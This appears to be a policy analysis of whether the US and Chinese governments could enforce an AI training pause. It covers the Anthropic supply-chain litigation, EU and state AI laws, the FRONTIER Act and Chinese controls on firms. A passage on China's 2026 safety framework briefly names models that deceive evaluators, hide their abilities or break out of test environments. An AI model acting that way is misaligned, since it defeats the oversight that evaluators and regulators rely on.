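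The Pentagon relied on two statutes, and the courts have split over them. 10 U.S.C. § 3252 defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a system. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, set aside the designation made under that law. She found that a supplier who openly enforces its contract is not an adversary committing sabotage. She also found that the government had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising it.

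The other statute, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld Anthropic's exclusion under it by two votes to one, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* recounts. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulates its model by training it to refuse certain tasks, whatever the company's motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she did not think the law treats honest and open restrictions as a risk of this kind. Anthropic said it was considering further review. The ruling concerns Pentagon work, and ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes that it does not bar Anthropic's products from the government as a whole.

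A government that wanted restraint could use its purchasing power in the same way, by buying only from labs that observe a compute cap. It could write that condition into every new AI contract within months, as Hegseth tried to do with "any lawful use". But a lab can refuse and give up the sales, as Anthropic did. Exclusion works on companies that value federal business more than what the government asks them to give up, and a long pause would require a frontier lab to give up a great deal.

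### Courts, elections and dependence on the labs

The major questions doctrine is the most serious legal obstacle to an industry-wide order. It makes courts sceptical when the executive claims vast powers from vague statutory language. Rozenshtein notes that the Supreme Court recently used it to strike down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs, which rested on IEEPA. He thinks an order under the DPA would be easier to defend, because Congress plainly meant that act to allow some economic compulsion, but that the legal case weakens as an order moves away from priority access to products a company already sells. A cap on every large training run in the country would be far from priority access.

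A compute cap would probably fare better against a First Amendment free-speech challenge than an order about a model's answers, because it limits the number of calculations regardless of the model's output. If a company's training choices are editorial choices, an order to retrain a model could force the company to express values it rejects. The Supreme Court accepted in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that some algorithmic selection of content is protected expression, though several justices doubted how broadly that applies. The appeals court in Washington rejected Anthropic's free-speech claim in September, but Judge Lin's finding of retaliation still stands.

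Congress could remove much of the legal doubt by passing a statute, which could also make the commitment last longer because a later president could not revoke it alone. Executive decisions ended the 2023 reporting duty, the control on model weights and the June licence requirement, all within fifteen months.

Companies also have access to the officials who use these powers. The Wall Street Journal reported that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, raised concerns about the two models' safeguards with the White House before the June letter. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Kessler would not confirm the report and said that the decision rested on the government's own assessment of the risks. If the report is right, a company's influence helped bring about a restriction, whereas people usually fear that lobbying will prevent one. Enforcement would also have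 depended partly on which executive contacted the government.

The same episode shows how much officials need the labs' knowledge. Kessler told Congress that the technical judgement came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing office inside the Commerce Department. But under the executive order of 2 June 2026, developers choose whether to show the government a model, up to 30 days before release. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the country has no trusted, standard way to evaluate a frontier model's security risks and so falls back on blunt measures. The government can sustain an 18-day suspension on disputed evidence, but for a pause of a year or more it would need evidence that persuades judges who have heard the companies' experts.

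### Whether a reluctant government is a powerless one

One reply is that Washington has mostly chosen not to control its AI companies, and that people mistake this for an inability to do so. The June suspension is good evidence of this. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* points out that the White House had settled on a voluntary framework and disclaimed any mandatory licensing only ten days earlier. Then it took two of the most capable models in the world offline in a single evening. When a congressman asked Kessler how he would make the next lab cooperate, he said companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal".

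That knowledge may matter more than the letter. On 26 June another developer said it was releasing its newest models to a small group of trusted partners first because the government had asked it to. The company had received no public order. A president who wanted a short pause could probably get much of it through phone calls backed by the threat of a licence requirement.

The Pentagon dispute supports a more modest conclusion. The government pushed hard: it threatened to invoke the DPA, its strongest industrial statute, excluded Anthropic from defence work and fought in two courts. Seven months later, the company still had not accepted its terms. The government never issued the DPA order, so whether one would have worked is unknown. The dispute differed from the June case mainly in what each side stood to lose. Anthropic could comply with the June letter at once and hope to have its models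 back within weeks, while the Pentagon wanted a lasting concession on something the company regarded as a principle.

An AI treaty would require something closer to the second kind of concession from every lab. On this evidence, the United States can halt the release of a particular model within hours and can probably delay several releases for some weeks by pressure alone. It has not shown that it can keep a whole industry below a training limit for years against the companies' will, and without a new statute a foreign government would have reason to doubt that it could.

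### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, and the director of the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and to his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

The announcement gave the Force no stated authority over companies, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*. The administration also has not given it a role in enforcing the White House Accord, the voluntary safety pledge that six technology companies had signed five days earlier. The Force is a coordinating body, though its members keep the powers of their own offices.

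It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should do about them, so the report would be due around the beginning of February 2027. According to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026), it will also review how companies report AI-related breaches and hacks, and how the government could respond better under its existing powers. That could help Washington keep a promise to share warnings about accidents. Clayton, who told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high," has said he will also consider what Congress could do, though Trump has ruled out federal regulation of AI.

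## Duties set by law in the European Union and the American states

The European Union and three American states (California, New York and Illinois) have passed laws on the most powerful AI models, but Congress has not. These laws mostly require companies to publish safety plans, report accidents and submit to checks. None limits how much compute a company may use for training.

### What the laws require

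The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers any company that puts a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks) on the European market, wherever the company is based. These companies must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Heavier duties apply when a model poses "systemic risk", which the act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The duties took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, could enforce them only from 2 August 2026.

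California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, has a higher compute threshold than the EU's AI Act and applies most of its duties only to companies with large revenues. New York's RAISE Act now closely resembles SB 53. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed that ban.

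| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the heaviest duties | Providers of models above 10²⁵ FLOP on the EU market | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP with annual revenue above $500 million | Same thresholds as California |
| Main duties | Evaluate the model, reduce severe risks, secure the weights | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report on each new model | Much the same as California |
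| Incident reports | Without undue delay | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Within 72 hours |
| Enforcer | European Commission | State attorney general | State attorney general |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Start of enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

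California's SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with the safety framework it publishes, which gives some legal force to the company's promises. If a lab commits in its framework to stop training when a model reaches a certain capability, continuing would break the law. But the company writes the framework and can weaken it, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

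Illinois's SB 315 also requires large developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028. California passed two related laws in 2026. SB 813 began as a plan for the state to designate private bodies to certify developers' safety practices, and AB 1405 began as a requirement for AI auditors to register with the state. Such laws could give foreign governments a more reliable view of what developers are doing, since an outside auditor's report is more believable than a company's account of itself.

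The labs have fought only some of these measures. OpenAI has urged Congress to build on state measures, including the Illinois law, which Anthropic also supports, according to Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal*. Their support suggests that they find audits and reports acceptable, but it gives little indication of how they would respond to a cap.

### One training run under all of these laws

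Suppose a lab in San Francisco with $20 billion in annual revenue plans a training run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and intends to sell the model in Europe and across the United States. It needs no one's permission to begin the run. California requires it to publish a safety framework, as does New York from January 2027.

If the run lasts 90 days at a steady pace, it passes the EU's 10²⁵ threshold on the third day and the American threshold of 10²⁶ after a month. The lab must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross the EU threshold, and it could know this before training starts. It does not have to wait for a reply.

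A lab does most of the compliance work when it releases a model. The European Union requires evaluations, adversarial tests and technical documentation, while California requires the lab to publish a report on the model's intended uses and its assessment of catastrophic risks. After release, the lab must report serious incidents to the authorities in both places. California also requires regular summaries of the risks from models the lab uses only internally. From 2028, the Illinois auditors would check the lab's compliance every year.

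None of these duties could directly stop the training run. The Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but only within the European market. The AI Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The European measure that comes closest to restricting training is the code of practice that companies can sign to show compliance with the act. Its safety chapter commits signatories to continue developing a model only if they themselves judge the risks acceptable, though the Commission can question that judgement. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused.

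The penalties also differ widely. This lab could be fined up to $600 million under European law, but at most $1 million for one violation in California. The California fine would be 0.005% of its annual revenue, which would not deter a company that expected the model to earn billions.

Europe's indirect influence could be larger than its legal power. Labs rarely train a separate model for each continent, so a condition for selling in Europe can change what a lab builds for everyone. A lab that earned a fifth of its $20 billion annual revenue in Europe would risk losing $4 billion a year. But this pressure works only on companies that want to sell the model in Europe. A lab that trained a system mainly to speed up its own research could keep it in California and lose no sales.

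### Who can promise what abroad

The US Constitution forbids states to make treaties and requires the consent of Congress for their agreements or compacts with foreign powers. States can still make some arrangements that fall short of these. California has signed non-binding climate memoranda with Chinese authorities and linked its carbon market to Quebec's. The first Trump administration sued over the Quebec arrangement, and in 2020 a federal judge rejected its claim that the link was an unconstitutional treaty or compact.

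California could therefore pass a compute limit that matched one in China, and each side could watch whether the other kept its law. But California could not make a binding commitment to China to maintain the limit. It also could not stop a lab from moving a training run to a data centre in Texas unless its law covered any company doing business in California, and companies would probably challenge such a law in court.

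The EU can conclude treaties, and under its AI Act it could promise another government that no large model will reach European customers without an evaluation for severe risks. It could make no commitment about a training run in California that never leads to a European product. Even for labs inside the EU, such as France's Mistral, a cap on training would need new legislation. The AI Act also does not cover models used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

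Only the federal government can make a treaty for the whole United States, but it has no frontier AI statute with which to carry one out. This is awkward for foreign negotiators because the American laws that bind the labs are state laws. States cannot sign treaties, and the federal government has been trying to override these laws for most of the past two years.

### Washington's attempts to override the states

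Pre-emption is the power of federal law to displace state law on the same subject. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, tried to use a budget bill to bar states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. Butler (2025), who directs a privacy group that campaigns against pre-emption, recalls in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* that 99 senators voted the proposal down. By March 2026 two attempts to attach pre-emption to unrelated legislation had failed, and Republican leaders hoped to add it to a package of children's online safety bills, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*.

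President Trump also tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. In Executive Order 14365 of December 2025, he set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over those laws and threatened to withhold some broadband money. In March 2026 the White House published a framework calling for a single national standard, but National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* points out that it was a four-page set of recommendations that displaced no state law. In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that a law like Colorado's conflicts with federal rules and is therefore overridden by them.

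None of this was a statute, and a president cannot repeal state laws by order. But pressure can lead a state to change its law without a court ruling. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act in May 2026 with a weaker law based on notices, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Colorado's act covered uses of AI such as hiring, not frontier training, so it is only a partial guide to what California would do.

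A federal law that pre-empted state laws would make a national commitment to industry-wide restraint easier to keep if it were at least as strict as California's, because the country would have one rule and one enforcer. Pre-emption would weaken the commitment if it removed state duties and put nothing, or something weaker, in their place.

### The bills in Congress

In September 2026 two senators tried to pass AI safety bills by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block by objecting. On 16 September John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked for a vote on requiring an emergency shutdown mechanism in advanced models. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Rand Paul, also a Republican, objected because a rule that broad might cover search engines and medical software.

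On 29 September Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, tried to pass a bill for mandatory safety reviews. It would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable standards. Developers would have had to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in imminent danger. Cruz objected that the bill gave the board and the department too much authority, and said he wanted a role for "independent judges", according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). He also wanted any federal law to address the patchwork of state rules. The Senate never voted on the bill, so the episode does not show whether a majority supported it.

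Cruz had been negotiating a different bill with the Republican leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) describes a version that would have let the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable precautions and send in government auditors. Under that version, federal courts would have had a part in any decision to block a model, and states could no longer have enforced some of their own laws. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by the end of September.

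#### What the FRONTIER Act would allow

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) comes closest to giving the federal government the power to stop training. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July with two more sponsors from each party. It would apply to models above 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers that had taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years would have to publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending would also need an assessment by a licensed verification body.

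Section 8 would let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a material, foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A provisional order would take effect as soon as the company received it and could last 45 days. The secretary could then issue a final order for 90 days and renew it repeatedly, making a new finding each time. Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional grounds.

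The penalty would be up to $10 million for each day of violation, and people who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years. At the maximum rate, the San Francisco lab from the earlier example would owe as much in 60 days as its maximum European fine. This is a much stronger deterrent than anything in the state laws.

Even so, the emergency power would be a poor basis for a pause agreed with China. Such a pause would cover every lab, including those whose models posed no immediate danger, but the secretary would have to justify each order by the risk from a particular company's model. A promise to a foreign government is not a ground for an order. The secretary would also have to lift the order once the danger had passed, even if the agreement still had years to run.

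The FRONTIER Act would also take some power away from federal officials. Any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophe only through the Act's emergency orders. An export-control letter like the one Anthropic received in June would need some other justification. Officials could raise the compute threshold but not lower it, and a lasting cap would require lowering it.

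The bill as introduced would bar states from imposing new substantive duties on developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. Trahan's office says the bill would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Critics object to a provision that would restrict states for three years. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Republican Utah legislator Doug Fiefia told a panel on 1 December (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

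#### After the November elections

Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections of 3 November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Trahan has since been rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it overrides only state laws weaker than its own rules. The new version would also add audits and disclosure for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of November, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

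Congress had passed neither a frontier safety law nor a pre-emption law by the start of December. Senate Democrats say they will make AI a priority when they take control in January, and Cruz hopes for common ground on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so the Democrats would have to win over at least four Republicans.

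Trump can veto any bill Congress passes, and he suggested in September that existing powers were enough. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate. That would require about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. Lawmakers could instead attach AI rules to a bill the president wants to sign. Lau and colleagues describe members of both parties trying in November to attach chip export controls to the annual defence bill.

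## How China's party-state controls technology companies

Chinese officials can restrain a technology company in more ways than American officials can, and companies rarely challenge them in court. The most important regulator for AI is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which polices the internet and answers to the Communist Party's leadership. The market regulator, several ministries, the state planning agency and the party's own organisations also have powers over companies.

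| Instrument | Who uses it | Legal basis | Speed | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party committees in firms | The party's organisation system | Party constitution, Company Law | Continuous | Political conformity, staff matters |
| Golden shares | State investment funds | Contract with the firm, after a 2017 CAC order on online news | Slow to arrange, quick to use | Content, some board decisions |
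| Service registration | CAC and its provincial offices | Rules of 2022 on algorithms and 2023 on generative AI | Weeks to months | Release to the Chinese public |
| Summonses | Almost any regulator | Cybersecurity Law and sector rules | Days | Anything the firm can quickly alter |
| Antitrust and data penalties | Market regulator, CAC | Anti-Monopoly Law, three data and cybersecurity laws | Four months to a year in the largest cases | Sales practices, data handling |
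| Exit bans and travel approval | Border authorities, on behalf of other agencies | Exit and entry law, new State Council rules of September 2026 | Immediate | Where key people can go |
| Purchase guidance | CAC and economic ministries | Usually no published order | Days to weeks | Which chips a firm buys |

Officials developed most of these instruments to control news, finance, competition and the movement of people. Few apply directly to training an AI model.

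### Party committees and golden shares

The party constitution calls for a party organisation in any company where at least three party members work, and the Company Law requires the company to let it operate. By the party's own count, 73% of private firms had one at the end of 2017. In a state-owned enterprise, the party committee discusses major decisions before the board does. A private company's committee normally has no such right, and much of its work is political study, recruiting members and passing on policy.

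Two studies give some idea of these committees' influence. In *Party Building or Noisy Signaling?* (2021), Lauren Yu-Hsin Lin and Curtis Milhaupt found that most listed state-owned firms had written a role for the party into their charters, as the party required, but only about 6% of listed private firms had. In *Social insurance with Chinese characteristics* (2016), Dong, Luo and Wei found that private firms with party organisations provided more social insurance for their workers, though some of that difference may reflect which firms set up party organisations. Paying for insurance is also a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a profitable model, and neither study tested whether firms would make a sacrifice that large.

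A golden share is a small state holding, often about 1%, that carries special rights. Sayari's *China's Use of Golden Shares* traces the practice to 2017, when the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) ordered online news providers to adopt a system of "special management". That year the CAC and the finance ministry also set up the China Internet Investment Fund, which has since invested in more than 40 technology companies, including ByteDance and the AI company SenseTime, according to Oman Observer's *China's golden tech grab*. Most of these investments do not appear to be golden shares, but the fund or its affiliates have taken board seats at ByteDance and the social media company Weibo.

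Golden shares can give the state a decisive vote or a veto over certain business decisions or, at internet companies, over content, according to Egypt Independent. At ByteDance and Alibaba, the state bought into Chinese subsidiaries, not the parent company. Little good research exists on whether golden shares change what companies do. The effect would be hard to isolate because ByteDance, for example, would take a call from the CAC seriously even if the state owned none of it. A state director may mainly give officials earlier notice of company plans, which would help them enforce a training limit if the director sat on the board that oversees training.

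### Summonses and limits on travel

Regulators often begin by summoning a company's managers and telling them what to correct. In June 2025 the CAC's Shanghai office summoned the operator of Zhumengdao, a companion app whose virtual characters had produced vulgar content, according to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*. A summons takes the government almost no effort, and managers know that heavier penalties can follow.

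In June and July 2026 the commerce ministry called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) for similar meetings about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) carried a Reuters report, based on unnamed sources, that the talks covered both closed and more open models, including some not yet released. Officials had not settled the scope of any limits, so the meetings were partly consultations. On 16 October the ministry published draft export controls covering AI technology and required companies to start registering such exports immediately, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

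The government also restricts foreign travel by the people who build AI models. By May 2026 agencies had told founders, researchers and executives at private AI firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, that they needed approval to travel abroad. The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* reports that officials decide whom to restrict based on their importance to the country as well as their rank. In September the government extended the requirement to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, even for short trips, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). Both reports came from Bloomberg and relied on unnamed sources.

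Separate State Council rules, described in ChinaTechNews' *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026), took effect on 15 September. They allow exit bans on people suspected of breaking export-control or technology-trade rules in ways that may threaten industrial or technological security. These rules and the travel approvals are meant to keep know-how in China. They could also support an agreed pause, because a team wanting to finish a forbidden model abroad would have trouble leaving. But engineers who expect such limits may go abroad earlier in their careers, before officials consider them important enough to restrict.

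### Telling companies which chips not to buy

In July 2025 the CAC summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, a chip the American company had made for the Chinese market. In September the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip. The government did not publish an order. In 2026 President Trump said Beijing had broadly refused to let Chinese companies buy the more powerful H200 because "they want to develop their own", according to ACS's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*. Trump is not a neutral source, since his administration had approved sales of the chip.

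Purchase guidance is the instrument closest to a limit on training compute. Chinese labs are short of advanced chips, and officials told them not to buy some that they wanted. A government that can do this could in principle ration chips to keep training runs below an agreed size. But officials were trying to create customers for Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei, so the companies' sacrifice served a national growth policy. Under an AI treaty, officials would have to ask for a similar sacrifice without offering domestic industry anything in return.

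### The campaign of 2020 to 2022

Between November 2020 and the middle of 2022 the party-state used many of these instruments against the country's largest internet companies.

China's crackdown on technology companies began with Ant Group, a payments and lending company controlled by Jack Ma. Ant had grown out of Alibaba, the online retailer he co-founded, and was about to raise about $34 billion by listing its shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong. It would have been the largest stock market listing ever. On 24 October 2020, Ma criticised Chinese financial regulation in a speech and said the banks had a pawnshop mentality. Regulators summoned him on 2 November. The next day, two days before trading was due to start, the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing, citing changes in regulation.

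*Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on how treaties might fail inside China, attributes the decision to central authorities who were alarmed by Ma's speech and nudged the securities regulator to act. It argues that Chinese agencies lose their apparent independence when the political mood changes. On that view, a foreign government should pay more attention to what the top leadership wants than to which agency has signed a document.

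In December 2020 the market regulator opened an antitrust investigation into Alibaba, which had pressed merchants not to sell on rival platforms. Less than four months later it fined the company 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion), or 4% of its 2019 domestic sales, when the law allowed up to 10%. Alibaba publicly accepted the fine and expressed gratitude for regulation. The regulator then supervised its compliance for three years, which is evidence that Chinese enforcement can continue after a campaign ends.

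Didi, a ride-hailing company, listed in New York on 30 June 2021 and raised about $4.4 billion. The CAC had earlier suggested that Didi delay the listing and check its data security, according to The Wall Street Journal, but it had not formally ordered a delay. On 2 July the CAC opened a cybersecurity review and stopped Didi from registering new users. Two days later it ordered app stores to remove the company's main app. In July 2022 it fined Didi about 8 billion yuan for breaking the cybersecurity, data security and personal information laws, and fined its chairman and president 1 million yuan each. By then Didi had left the New York exchange. Its app did not return to Chinese app stores until January 2023.

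The campaign soon went beyond individual companies. In July 2021 the government banned for-profit tutoring of children in school subjects, which destroyed most of a large industry. In August it limited under-18s to three hours of online games in a normal week, and it approved no new games for about nine months. In October the market regulator fined Meituan, a food delivery company, 3.4 billion yuan. The tutoring and gaming rules restrained whole industries, and the tutoring ban went further than the limits in most AI proposals.

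The fines were a small part of the campaign's cost. By commonly cited estimates, Chinese technology companies lost more than $1 trillion in market value. Alibaba's New York shares fell about 80% between October 2020 and October 2022. Didi sold its shares at $14 each, and they were worth little more than $2 when it left the New York exchange a year later. Venture investment in China reached a record in 2021 and then fell sharply in 2022. Some of these losses had other causes, including China's pandemic lockdowns, rising American interest rates and the threat that American exchanges would expel Chinese companies.

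The leadership changed course as the economy weakened. In April 2022, with Shanghai under lockdown, the party's Politburo promised to support internet platforms. By April 2023 Beijing had signalled the end of the campaign but still sought control, according to Hinrich Foundation's *How China's Tech Crackdown Impacts Foreign Investment* (2023). In February 2025 President Xi Jinping met entrepreneurs including Ma and Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek.

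The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang explains such swings in *High Wire* (2024). Top leaders cannot supervise every industry, so they send broad signals about what they want. When they want growth, agencies go easy on companies. When the signal changes, many agencies crack down at once to show their zeal, and none is responsible for the combined damage. When the leaders see the damage, they order a retreat. If she is right, the first months of a Chinese AI pause might be stricter than the agreement required, and the risk of a retreat would come later, as the damage mounted.

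### How registration works

China's registration system for AI services is the closest thing either country has to a standing licence for releasing a model. It started in March 2022 with rules for recommendation algorithms, the software that selects the posts or videos a user sees. The rules required a company to register within ten working days of starting a service that could influence public opinion, as ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* explains. Rules issued in July 2023 led to checks on generative AI before release.

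Companies usually begin with informal talks at the CAC's provincial office, according to the compliance firm Tech Jacks Solutions. They then run tests on the model and submit the results. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, says in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* that companies next give the CAC accounts and online access so that officials can test the model themselves. Historically, he says, companies have not had to hand over the weights. People who have been through the process told ChinaTalk that its procedures are loosely defined and keep changing.

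The tests mainly concern what the model writes. The standard behind them lists 31 risks and requires the most rigorous testing for the category that includes undermining national unity and social stability. ChinaTalk's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* concludes that the standard is meant to secure political censorship at a minimum. A company needs at least 2,000 test questions covering the 31 risks. It also needs 500 prompts that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer, so that a model cannot pass by refusing everything. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a translation of the final standard by the Georgetown University research centre CSET, questions how far officials can enforce the stricter requirements when Chinese companies compete fiercely and update their models quickly.

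In 2023 registration delayed AI releases across much of the industry. Sheehan says companies waited three to six months while regulators finished the rules and worked through the first approvals, which were then essentially licences. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie in March but did not open it to the public until 31 August. The delay is the best precedent for a Chinese promise about releases because it affected much of the industry for months, whereas the American suspension of Anthropic's two models affected one company for 18 days.

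Registration has since become routine. The CAC had registered 439 generative AI services by the end of June 2025, including 93 in the previous three months, or about 31 a month, according to MLex (2025). Digital Policy Alert's *Chinese Cyberspace Administration registration of generative AI services* counts 124 more in July and August 2026, or 62 a month. Sheehan now calls the system a burdensome compliance regime in which outright refusals are rare.

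The rules apply only to services offered to the public in China. A company that trains a model for research or its own use does not have to register it.

### Rules on training and dangerous capabilities

Chinese officials have begun to write about the risks that concern American safety researchers. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which the national standards committee TC260 published in September under the CAC's guidance, warns of models that deceive their evaluators, hide their abilities or break out of test environments to attack real systems. It also warns that AI could improve itself faster than people can foresee or control, and calls for work on common rules for catastrophic risks. Its safety guidelines for developing models are not law.

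In May 2026 the CAC, the state planner and the industry ministry issued a policy on AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Developers must improve their ability to detect, block and recover from agents' improper behaviour, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. China has also started drafting a compulsory national standard for agent safety. Brian Tse, who heads Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore, said it would be the world's first. This standard could matter more than the policy because companies would have to follow it.

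China is preparing more AI safety standards. At a Shanghai meeting in May 2026 attended by more than 200 organisations, a standards group on AI safety discussed 16 proposed national standards, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). A state-backed research institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, runs safety evaluations and issues certificates, but ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes these evaluations as tests that companies are invited to join. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, written after an earlier edition of the framework, observed that the CAC was relying on such technical documents to keep its influence and was in no hurry to issue new binding rules.

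A few Chinese rules cover model training. The 2023 measures require companies that offer services to the public to use lawfully obtained training data. In August 2025, ministries published a draft on ethics review. According to Mondaq's summary, it would require outside experts to re-examine certain research and development projects, including work on highly autonomous decision systems, after an initial review. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, a 2026 issue of Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, also covers ethics review regulations. A regulator could use such reviews to question a dangerous project before it finished, but could not use them to enforce a cap without a clear limit on capability or compute.

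None of these documents sets a compute threshold like those in the European Union and California, or requires a company to ask permission before starting a large training run. China's rules usually apply when a product reaches the public or could influence many people. For example, the draft rules on companion chatbots required a safety assessment when a service reached 1 million registered users (Picozza, 2026, *China's Draft Regulations On Human-Like AI*). A lab could train a very powerful model for its own researchers without reaching that many users.

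Companies' internal use of AI is also mostly unregulated. They must report cybersecurity incidents that are serious enough, most of them within four hours according to Mondaq, and this duty could cover an AI agent that escaped from a lab. Lawmakers added a clause on AI to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, but AI Safety in China found no new legal requirements in it.

The rules seem likely to change first for dangerous capabilities. Sheehan said in July 2026 that the required tests did not cover cyberattacks, but he expects the CAC to add them to the existing procedure. The CAC had just made the AI company MiniMax add safeguards against generating malicious code. If a Chinese lab built a model with the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos, Sheehan thinks the government would first use it to find weaknesses in its own systems and important infrastructure, and would allow a wider release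 later. China could thus delay a release without a new law.

### What Beijing's control is worth to another state

The argument for taking a Chinese promise seriously is that the state can act quickly and across a whole industry. Regulators stopped what would have been the largest share sale in history a day after summoning Jack Ma, and restricted Didi within days of its listing. In 2023 they delayed the release of chatbots across the industry. They now also have a say over foreign travel by many of the people who would be needed to build a forbidden model. If the leadership agreed to a pause, a Chinese lab could not realistically expect a court to let it continue.

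The Didi case also shows how this control can fail. Didi reportedly received a warning but listed its shares anyway, because it took the warning as a suggestion rather than an order. A lab close to an important result could make the same mistake about an informal request to pause. The heavy penalties that followed probably made other companies more careful, but they came after Didi had sold its shares. Punishing a lab after it had trained a dangerous model would likewise do little to reassure the other country.

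Beijing would also need its own agencies to cooperate. Authority over AI is divided among the CAC, several ministries, the police, the security services and the armed forces, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Sheehan thinks agencies will always compete, but says China has a clear channel for checking models before release. It has no such channel for approving a training run.

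A more basic objection is that the party's power over companies does not bind the party itself. The leadership can tell labs to resume training as quickly as it told them to stop, and Chinese courts would not hold it to a promise made abroad. The United States has a similar problem when a limit rests only on a president's order, but repealing a statute would take a public vote in Congress.

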